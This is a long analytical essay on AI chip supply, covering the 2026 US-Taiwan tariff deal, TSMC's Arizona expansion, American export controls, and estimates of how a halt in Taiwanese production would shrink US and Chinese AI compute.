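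The January 2026 agreement with Taiwan lowered the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and gave Taiwan's chipmakers special treatment under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. While a Taiwanese company is building new capacity in the United States, it can import chips equal to up to 2.5 times that planned capacity without paying the Section 232 tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

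Suppose a company builds a plant for 10,000 wafers a month. It can import the equivalent of 25,000 wafers a month tariff-free during construction and 15,000 afterwards. If it uses the whole allowance once the plant is running, the plant will make 10,000 of the company's 25,000 monthly wafers for the American market, or 40%. A company can therefore follow the agreement closely and still make most of its chips in Taiwan.

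American and Taiwanese accounts differ on the size of the investment. A Commerce Department statement published by the department's standards agency, NIST (2026), describes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion of "additional Taiwan investment". Pollard and Brown describe the second sum as credit guarantees, which help companies borrow but don't oblige them to build anything. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, warned that adding the two sums exaggerates how much money Taiwan is committing.

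When Trump introduced the chip tariff in January 2026, it charged 25% on certain advanced chips, including H200s bound for China, but exempted chips for American data centres. According to UDN, packaging in Arizona would let TSMC's customers avoid a tariff of at least 15% on chips returning from Taiwan. Nvidia would get that benefit on its American sales only if Washington ended the exemption, so the threat of future tariffs has probably influenced TSMC more than the current tariff.

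It is hard to know how much of the Arizona expansion the government caused. TSMC announced its first fab two years before the CHIPS Act, and it attributes the latest $100 billion to demand from American customers. The Commerce Department attributes the same money to the deal with Taiwan. Both probably contributed. But Wei's refusal to give a schedule suggests that TSMC would build more slowly if demand collapsed, whatever it had promised.

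### From 15% to 40%

Forecasts of the U.S. share of advanced chipmaking range from under 15% to about 30%, and the government's goal is 40%, but these figures measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | Lien Hsien-ming | Share of TSMC's most advanced production that takes place in the United States | 2029 |
| 22% | TrendForce | American share of the world's advanced capacity, from all companies | 2030 |
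| 28% | Semiconductor Industry Association | American share of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres | 2032 |
| About 30% | TSMC | Arizona's share of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below | When its first six fabs are complete |
| 40% | US government | Share of Taiwan's chip supply chain that should move to the United States | January 2029 |

Lien's estimate and TrendForce's could both be right. Suppose TSMC has 80% of the world's advanced capacity and puts 15% of its share in Arizona. Its Arizona plants would then have 12% of the world's advanced capacity. If Intel and Samsung have another 10% of the world's total in the United States, the American share is 22%.

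Lien made his estimate in January 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). He argued that TSMC would struggle to open its third Arizona fab by 2029. That now looks too pessimistic, since equipment is due there in September 2027. His estimate could still prove right, because TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan. UDN reports that 13 of the nearly 20 plants TSMC is building worldwide are in Taiwan.

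TrendForce's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) forecasts that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030. The forecast is from March 2025 and leaves out the extra $100 billion, but few of the plants it will fund are likely to be running by 2030. The 71% figure is well below the 90% that people often quote for Taiwan, mainly because TrendForce usually counts processes as old as 16 nanometres as advanced.

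The 28% forecast comes from a 2024 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. The association represents American chip companies and wanted Congress to continue the subsidies, so it had reason to highlight what the subsidies could achieve. The forecast also assumed that Intel and Samsung would build what they had announced, but both have since delayed plants.

TSMC's own figure is from April 2025. In January 2026 the company said only that a significant share of its future 2-nanometre capacity would be in the United States and that Taiwan would remain its main base, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

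The 40% is a goal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set for the end of Trump's term. It covers Taiwan's whole supply chain, and Lutnick didn't explain how he would measure it. TSMC expects only 30% of its newest capacity to be in Arizona after it finishes six fabs there, and most of those aren't built yet. The United States therefore has almost no chance of getting 40% of the supply chain by January 2029.

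The forecasts for fabs also leave out packaging and memory. The United States could have 28% of the world's advanced logic capacity and still need Asian factories to make an AI accelerator.

### Intel, Samsung and American memory

Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge processors in its own fabs. In 2025 it began volume production in Arizona with its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The US government bought about 10% of Intel that August, and Nvidia agreed the next month to invest $5 billion. But the investment didn't commit Nvidia to having Intel manufacture its accelerators, and so far Intel has used 18A mostly for its own products. Intel has also postponed its large Ohio project until at least 2030.

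Samsung has built a fab in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips there for Tesla, after struggling for years to find customers for the plant. The contract makes the fab an alternative to TSMC for one large American company. But Samsung is a far smaller foundry, and yields on Samsung's newest processes have had trouble matching TSMC's.

An analyst told Wei in July that several American companies were talking to Intel and Samsung. Wei replied that switching foundries takes about five years. A chip designer has to learn the new process, adapt its design, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a determined customer could probably move faster. But according to NOWnews, Wei said in October that every AI customer was still working with TSMC, which suggests that none had yet replaced it.

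TSMC may also build in Texas. Hindustan Times reports that the company has considered a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County and told officials that a property tax break would decide whether it builds there. TSMC is also discussing Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan in the state. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that it would run any fab it takes part in. Its Texas fabs would add to production in the United States, but the same Taiwanese company would run them.

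Memory will take longer. Micron expects the first wafers from a new fab in Boise, Idaho, in mid-2027. In January 2026 it broke ground on a much larger site in New York, which should start production around 2030. It also plans to package HBM in the United States. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana and aims to open it in the second half of 2028. That plant will stack and test memory dies, but the dies will still come from South Korea.

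If these plans stay on schedule, the United States could make complete AI accelerators around 2029, with processor dies from Phoenix, memory from Idaho and packaging in Arizona. These accelerators would be a small share of what Nvidia sells, and the factories would still depend on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials. A delay at the memory or packaging plant would push back the date, regardless of how many fabs TSMC had opened.

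### How American rules reach foreign factories

Foreign chip factories depend on American technology, which lets the United States restrict chips that it doesn't make. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which can require an American export licence for a product made entirely abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment that is itself a product of American technology.

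Here is how it works for an AI chip that a Chinese company designs and wants TSMC to make:

1. The designers almost certainly use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, all of which develop much of it in the United States.
2. TSMC makes the chip with tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.
3. The chip therefore falls under American rules, although it never passes through the United States.
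4. If the chip is powerful enough, or the customer is on a restricted list, TSMC needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship it.

TSMC could in theory ignore the rule, since it is a Taiwanese company with most of its factories in Taiwan. But it would risk fines and the loss of American tools and spare parts. It would also risk losing business from Nvidia, its largest customer, and Apple, which is close behind. In 2020 Washington applied the rule to Huawei, then one of TSMC's biggest customers. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and made its last shipments in September. Washington has since extended the same approach to advanced AI chips for China in general and, from December 2024, to the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

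The United States has more control over the chip supply than its share of manufacturing suggests, because chipmaking relies on American tools and design software that are hard to replace. A fab needs many kinds of machine and has to adjust its whole process when it changes one. TSMC and the software companies spend years preparing design software for each new process.

The rule works only if TSMC knows who its customer really is, which is why Huawei could get around it by buying through Sophgo.

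The United States also needs its allies' help to control the most important chipmaking machines. ASML's lithography machines contain American parts, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the United States could try to control them directly, but it has mostly negotiated instead. When it extended the rule to more foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Applying the rule to those countries might work once, but it would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a strong reason to stop using American parts, and the rule would then no longer cover their machines.

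Taiwan also has leverage. It can delay the transfer of TSMC's newest process to Arizona, and its companies' investments helped it win lower tariffs. South Korea's dominance in memory chips may become just as valuable while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) remains scarce.

American export rules can do much more to stop production for China than to increase it for American companies. The Commerce Department can forbid TSMC to make a chip for Huawei, but it can't make TSMC produce more wafers for Nvidia, or replace lost wafers if Taiwan's factories stop. Wei said "I don't have any more wafers to share with you" at the December ceremony in Phoenix, to an audience that included the heads of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm.

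## Does a country need its own fabs to develop frontier AI?

So far, a country has not needed its own fabs to develop frontier AI. The United States leads in AI even though foreign factories make most of its accelerators. Taiwan and South Korea make the hardest parts but have no model near the frontier. Every AI developer still needs access to fabs somewhere, however. If a blockade or war stopped Taiwanese production for a year, the United States would end up with roughly 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Fabs in Arizona would reduce the loss only if American plants could also package the chips, which they can't yet do in quantity.

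### Countries with and without fabs

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that all fifty top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) come from the United States or China. The two countries also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

| Country | Advanced fabs at home | Where its accelerators come from | Models in the top fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
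| United States | A few | Mostly Taiwan, with South Korean memory | Yes |
| China | Yes, but without EUV | Its own factories, imports, smuggling and rental | Yes |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's | Its own factories, with imported memory | No |
| South Korea | Yes, and most of the world's HBM | Mostly imports | No |
| Britain, France | No | Imports | No |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | No | Imports, on American terms | No |

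Taiwan and South Korea show that having fabs is not enough to produce frontier models. Permission to buy chips is not enough either. British and French companies can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford, but neither country has a model in the top fifty, even though France has a well-known developer in Mistral. DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it, so the ranking presumably counts its models as American.

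Money explains much of the difference. Five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion in total, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. If all the processors were Blackwells, five gigafactories would have 1.25 million H100e, about as much as Colossus 2 already has.

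The Gulf states can afford AI chips, but their main problem has been getting access to them. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. These could provide as much computing power as 1.25 million Nvidia H100s, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production. A country with no fabs could therefore import more computing power in a year than China's largest chip designer produces. In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Their Falcon models are still well behind the frontier.

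This is a tiny sample, and the countries differ in much more than their fabs. The United States has the richest technology companies and the largest cloud providers. It also has unusually secure access to Taiwan's factories and influence over TSMC that Britain lacks. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

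No leading AI country has suddenly lost access to foreign fabs. China comes closest, but it lost access in stages and kept finding ways to get foreign-made chips. So the comparison supports only the conclusion that a country can lead in AI without many fabs of its own while trade continues.

### What American developers run short of

American developers are allowed to buy any chip on the market but still can't get enough. In 2024 and 2025 they most often ran short of electricity for data centres, according to CNAS, but by May 2026 chip supply was the tightest limit.

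Rental prices support this. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The rental price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose about 15% between January and mid-March, from $4.40 to $5.04 an hour.

The limited supply of leading-edge wafers is one cause. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Some production lines now have little capacity left for AI companies to take from phone makers. TSMC also reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses.

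Memory is at least as scarce. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

The evidence on packaging is mixed. CNAS quotes SemiAnalysis describing CoWoS packaging supply as "tight but easing", but also notes that a CoWoS shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million. Packaging was still short in July, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October, TSMC promised to provide enough packaging, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

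Electricity could easily become the tightest limit again. But C.C. Wei said on TSMC's October earnings call that the company had sent its own teams to check the progress and power supply of American data centres, and that the results were good. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, since it would lose a lot of money if it built fabs for chips that data centres could not power.

But AI chips need a lot of power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster needs 130–180 megawatts. If the American stock of chips grows from 31 million to 81 million H100e in a year, as current trends suggest, and each new chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the additional chips would need 26–36 gigawatts. That is 5–7% of average American electricity use, though more efficient chips would reduce it. Voters may also restrict data centres. According to Yasheng Huang's *The China Shock in the AI Era*, voters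 in ten states considered 40 local ballot measures in November to tighten restrictions on data centres, and 30 of the measures won more than 70% of the vote.

Money has limited the largest companies' suppliers, but not yet the companies themselves. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the release of ChatGPT. Memory makers were losing money, and chipmakers remembered the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders and then didn't need the chips. TSMC now plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. The five American companies are spending about eleven times as much, and they rely on factories whose owners invested far more cautiously than they did.

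Debt finances a growing share of the AI boom. If lenders lost confidence, developers could quickly run short of money instead of chips, and domestic fabs would not fix that shortage.

### Would more American fabs add chips or move them?

A new fab relieves the chip shortage if it adds to the world's output, wherever it is. If TSMC builds a plant in Phoenix instead of in Taiwan, American developers get the same number of chips.

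The limited supply of chipmaking tools makes this kind of relocation quite likely. TSMC said in October that tools were in tight supply, though it had planned ahead with its suppliers. If toolmakers can equip only ten new fabs a year, moving three of them to Arizona doesn't increase the total.

But TSMC can't expand in Taiwan without limit. In January its managers called the island's electricity supply their first concern, according to StatementDog. The company is also adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, although it doesn't normally add fabs for a process that has already reached its planned capacity. With 13 plants already planned or under way in Taiwan, at least some of the Arizona capacity is probably additional to what TSMC would otherwise have built there.

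A fab owned by a company other than TSMC would be more likely to add to total chipmaking capacity, because TSMC's caution would no longer limit how fast the whole industry expands. Intel and Samsung could add capacity if customers trusted their processes, and Micron could add it in memory.

None of this helps quickly, because a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Customers had fully booked TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before it broke ground, according to CNAS. Making chips in the United States also doesn't reserve them for American developers, since TSMC sells wafers from Phoenix to any customer with a contract.

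CNAS recommends keeping chips away from China, which would work sooner. It describes chip supply as zero-sum, citing Nvidia's switch of TSMC capacity from H200s to its newer Rubin chips when sales to China stalled in March. The trade-off is real but modest. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November were equivalent to about 2% of the American stock.

### If Taiwan stopped making chips

An interruption in Taiwan would stop the flow of new chips but wouldn't switch off the installed ones. The damage therefore depends on how fast the stock would have grown. If it would have grown g-fold in a year, a halt of t years leaves it at

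1/gᵗ of its expected size

Epoch AI found that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year it measured. If growth at that rate stopped for twelve months, capacity would be 1/2.6, or 38%, of what it would otherwise have been. After two years, it would be 15%.

The American stock was about 31 million H100e in October 2026, by the estimates given earlier. TSMC's Arizona fab could make dies for perhaps 2 million Blackwells a year if Apple kept its share of the wafers, or 5.2 million if Nvidia got them all. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 5 million or 13 million H100e a year.

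| US stock after a twelve-month halt in Taiwan | H100e | Share of expected stock |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 81 million | 100% |
| No new chips | 31 million | 38% |
| Arizona supplies 2 million Blackwells | 36 million | 45% |
| Arizona supplies 5.2 million Blackwells | 44 million | 55% |

The two Arizona rows assume that American plants could package the dies and that memory could still arrive from South Korea. TSMC's Arizona packaging plant isn't due until about 2029, and Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to use Intel's packaging. The realistic figure for a halt in 2027 is therefore close to 38%.

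The first few weeks would be easier than the table suggests, because servers already in Mexico and Texas would still reach their buyers. After that, worn-out chips would be hard to replace. If 5% of all chips failed during the year, the stock would fall to 36% of its expected size.

AI progress would slow but probably wouldn't stop. The estimates of algorithmic progress cited earlier imply that better methods make compute 2.8 to 4 times more productive each year. With 2.6-fold growth in chips, effective compute normally grows 7- to 10-fold a year. Better methods account for slightly more than half of this growth on a logarithmic scale, and researchers could keep looking for them on the chips they have.

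Training runs would also continue, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy less than a thousandth of the American stock of AI chips for 100 days. Customers would notice the shortage first, through higher prices and tighter usage limits, and developers would have to give up some experiments to serve them.

That assumes the companies could still pay their bills. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* argues that a serious disruption would halt the boom and shake stock markets. In January, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip factories would be "an economic apocalypse".

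### What the published scenarios assume

The best-known estimate of the damage covers the whole economy rather than AI specifically. A 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that American output would fall by 11% if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. The report also came before most of the AI boom and before TSMC's Arizona fab opened, so it is a poor guide to how many accelerators developers would lose.

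In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade. Input-output models usually assume that industries can't easily switch to other parts, which is reasonable for the first months of a crisis but less so later.

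A war might not fit either model. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that in a shooting war, one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. Even if China captured the island, it would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate, so the main effect would be the loss of Taiwanese production for everyone. Rebuilding would take years. The 38% in the example applies to fabs that restart after twelve months, which is more plausible for a blockade.

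China could also tighten its control in small steps. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script* quotes a scenario by the writer Freymann in which China's actions alarm Washington but "do not automatically rupture any supply chains". Chips would keep leaving Taiwan at first, but Beijing would gain the power to decide who got them. American fabs would then be useful even if they never had to replace Taiwan's full output, because they would make the threat of losing those chips less frightening.

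Nobody outside Beijing knows how likely any of this is. The Straits Times cites a US intelligence assessment that Chinese leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

### Would China gain ground?

China would gain relative to the United States, but not nearly enough to catch up. Under the forecasts given earlier, the American stock would be nine or ten times China's by late 2027 without an interruption.

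Suppose Taiwan stops making chips for a year. The United States would stay at 31 million. China had about 4.6 million in October, including 1 million that it rented abroad and would probably lose in a war. If it lost those and its factories added 1.2 million, roughly their present annual output, it would have 4.8 million. The American advantage would be 6.5-fold, slightly less than today.

But Chinese factories would probably make fewer chips than that, because a war could cut off their Japanese materials, Dutch engineers and foreign memory. If Chinese production stopped completely as well, the US advantage would be about 8.6-fold. Aqib Zakaria gave ChinaTalk a rougher count in October that favours the United States even more, with over 30 million H100e against about 1 million from Chinese-designed chips in China and almost another million rented abroad.

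Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Chinese AI chips now come from Chinese factories, so China and the United States have separate supply chains. According to *Taiwan war timelines*, a war over Taiwan would probably disrupt Chinese chipmaking less, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs.

Epoch AI's finding that China is 2.7 times as exposed covers the whole economy, so it need not contradict this. China could lose the chips for its phones, computers and machinery while SMIC kept making Ascend chips. An interruption could therefore hurt China's economy more even if it hurt its AI supply less.

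Lawfare notes that many people have thought of Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", because China wouldn't want to destroy factories it relied on. American export controls have cut China off from the most advanced of those factories, so it has less to lose if they were destroyed. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* makes a related argument, that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China stopped relying on Taiwanese production before the United States did.

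Epoch AI's figures suggest that China still has a lot to lose from a war, and a 6.5-fold deficit in computing power gives it little reason to start one. If Chinese factories kept adding the equivalent of 1.2 million H100 chips a year and the United States added none, China would need more than 20 years to catch up. If Chinese output doubled every year, it would still need about five years.

### Smaller shocks

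Chip supply has already recovered from several smaller disruptions. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled orders because they expected a slump, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, unfinished cars sat on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that carmakers lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021. The cancelled orders were enough to cause this shortage without any fab closing.

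The 2026 Iran war tested Taiwan more directly. The island imports most of its fuel, including a lot of natural gas, and chip factories use helium for cooling. Qatar exports natural gas and helium through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran effectively blockaded. Chmura, an American economics firm, warned of looming energy and helium shortages in Taiwan, which supplied 94% of American GPU imports as of January.

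Taiwanese chip production doesn't seem to have suffered much. TSMC's revenue grew by 12% in the second quarter and 16% in the third, and the company raised its growth forecast for the year. Higher prices might hide a small fall in output, but not the large fall that a serious shortage of gas or helium would cause. Epoch AI predicted in April that a long crisis probably wouldn't derail the expansion of AI computing, though it might slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

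TSMC kept its factories running through a disruption to its imports. A blockade of Taiwan itself would be much worse, because it would stop both fuel imports and chip exports.

### Is self-sufficiency worth the price?

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States gains a great deal from having Taiwan make its chips. Nvidia and Qualcomm avoid spending tens of billions of dollars on fabs and put the money into design, where American companies lead. The center supports some American production but thinks the United States would probably need decades to match Taiwan's skilled workforce and cluster of suppliers.

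Full self-sufficiency looks unattainable for any country. Jacobs reports that current projects should raise American chipmaking capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that this would still be only about 10% of world output across all kinds of chip. A country that made all its own processors would also need lithography machines, memory, packaging and chemicals. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) adds raw materials and energy to the list, and argues that American debates about AI focus too much on areas where the country is already strong.

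Tariffs meant to force chip production home can also reduce the amount of computing a country buys. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) assumes that every 1% rise in the price of computing equipment cuts purchases by 1.15%. On that assumption, a tariff that raised prices by 10% would cut purchases by about 11.5%. AI developers are probably less sensitive to price at the moment, since they are buying all the equipment they can get, but universities and smaller companies are more sensitive than they are.

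The reply is that a country can insure itself against the worst case without making everything, and that even expensive insurance can be worth buying. A rough calculation supports this. TSMC's overseas fabs, including those in Japan, cost it about $3.5 billion a year in lost profit. If the 35% tax credit applied to the whole $265 billion Arizona plan, it would cost taxpayers $93 billion, or about $9 billion a year over a decade. The insurance would then cost about $13 billion a year, though this total counts some money twice because the credit pays for part of TSMC's extra costs.

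American output is about $30 trillion a year, so the 11% loss in the 2022 forecast would be $3.3 trillion if it lasted a year. With a 2% chance of such a cutoff each year, the expected loss is $66 billion a year. The fabs would pay for themselves if they prevented a fifth of that expected loss.

American fabs would offer little protection until American plants can also package the dies. Packaging should therefore come first, and it is also cheaper. TSMC spends 70–80% of its capital budget on advanced processes and only 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and related items. Washington has focused for years on the number of fabs, but building a packaging plant earlier would have done more for American security.

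Fabs in friendly countries could provide some of the same protection at lower cost. TSMC expects to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028, and Samsung already has advanced fabs in South Korea. But both countries are uncomfortably close to Taiwan, and Japan's prime minister has said that an attack on the island could threaten Japan's survival. Stockpiling finished chips would be quicker, but scarce accelerators would sit unused while better ones came out.

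Smaller countries cannot be self-sufficient in chips, and they can also lose access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Access to Fable from abroad returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such dependence to satellite navigation. The United States could deny its allies GPS in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

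They recommend government-controlled data centres that run open-weight models for important services. These would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, much less than a national frontier model or a fab. The chips would still be imported, but a country that already has the chips and the model's weights can keep using both if its suppliers cut it off.
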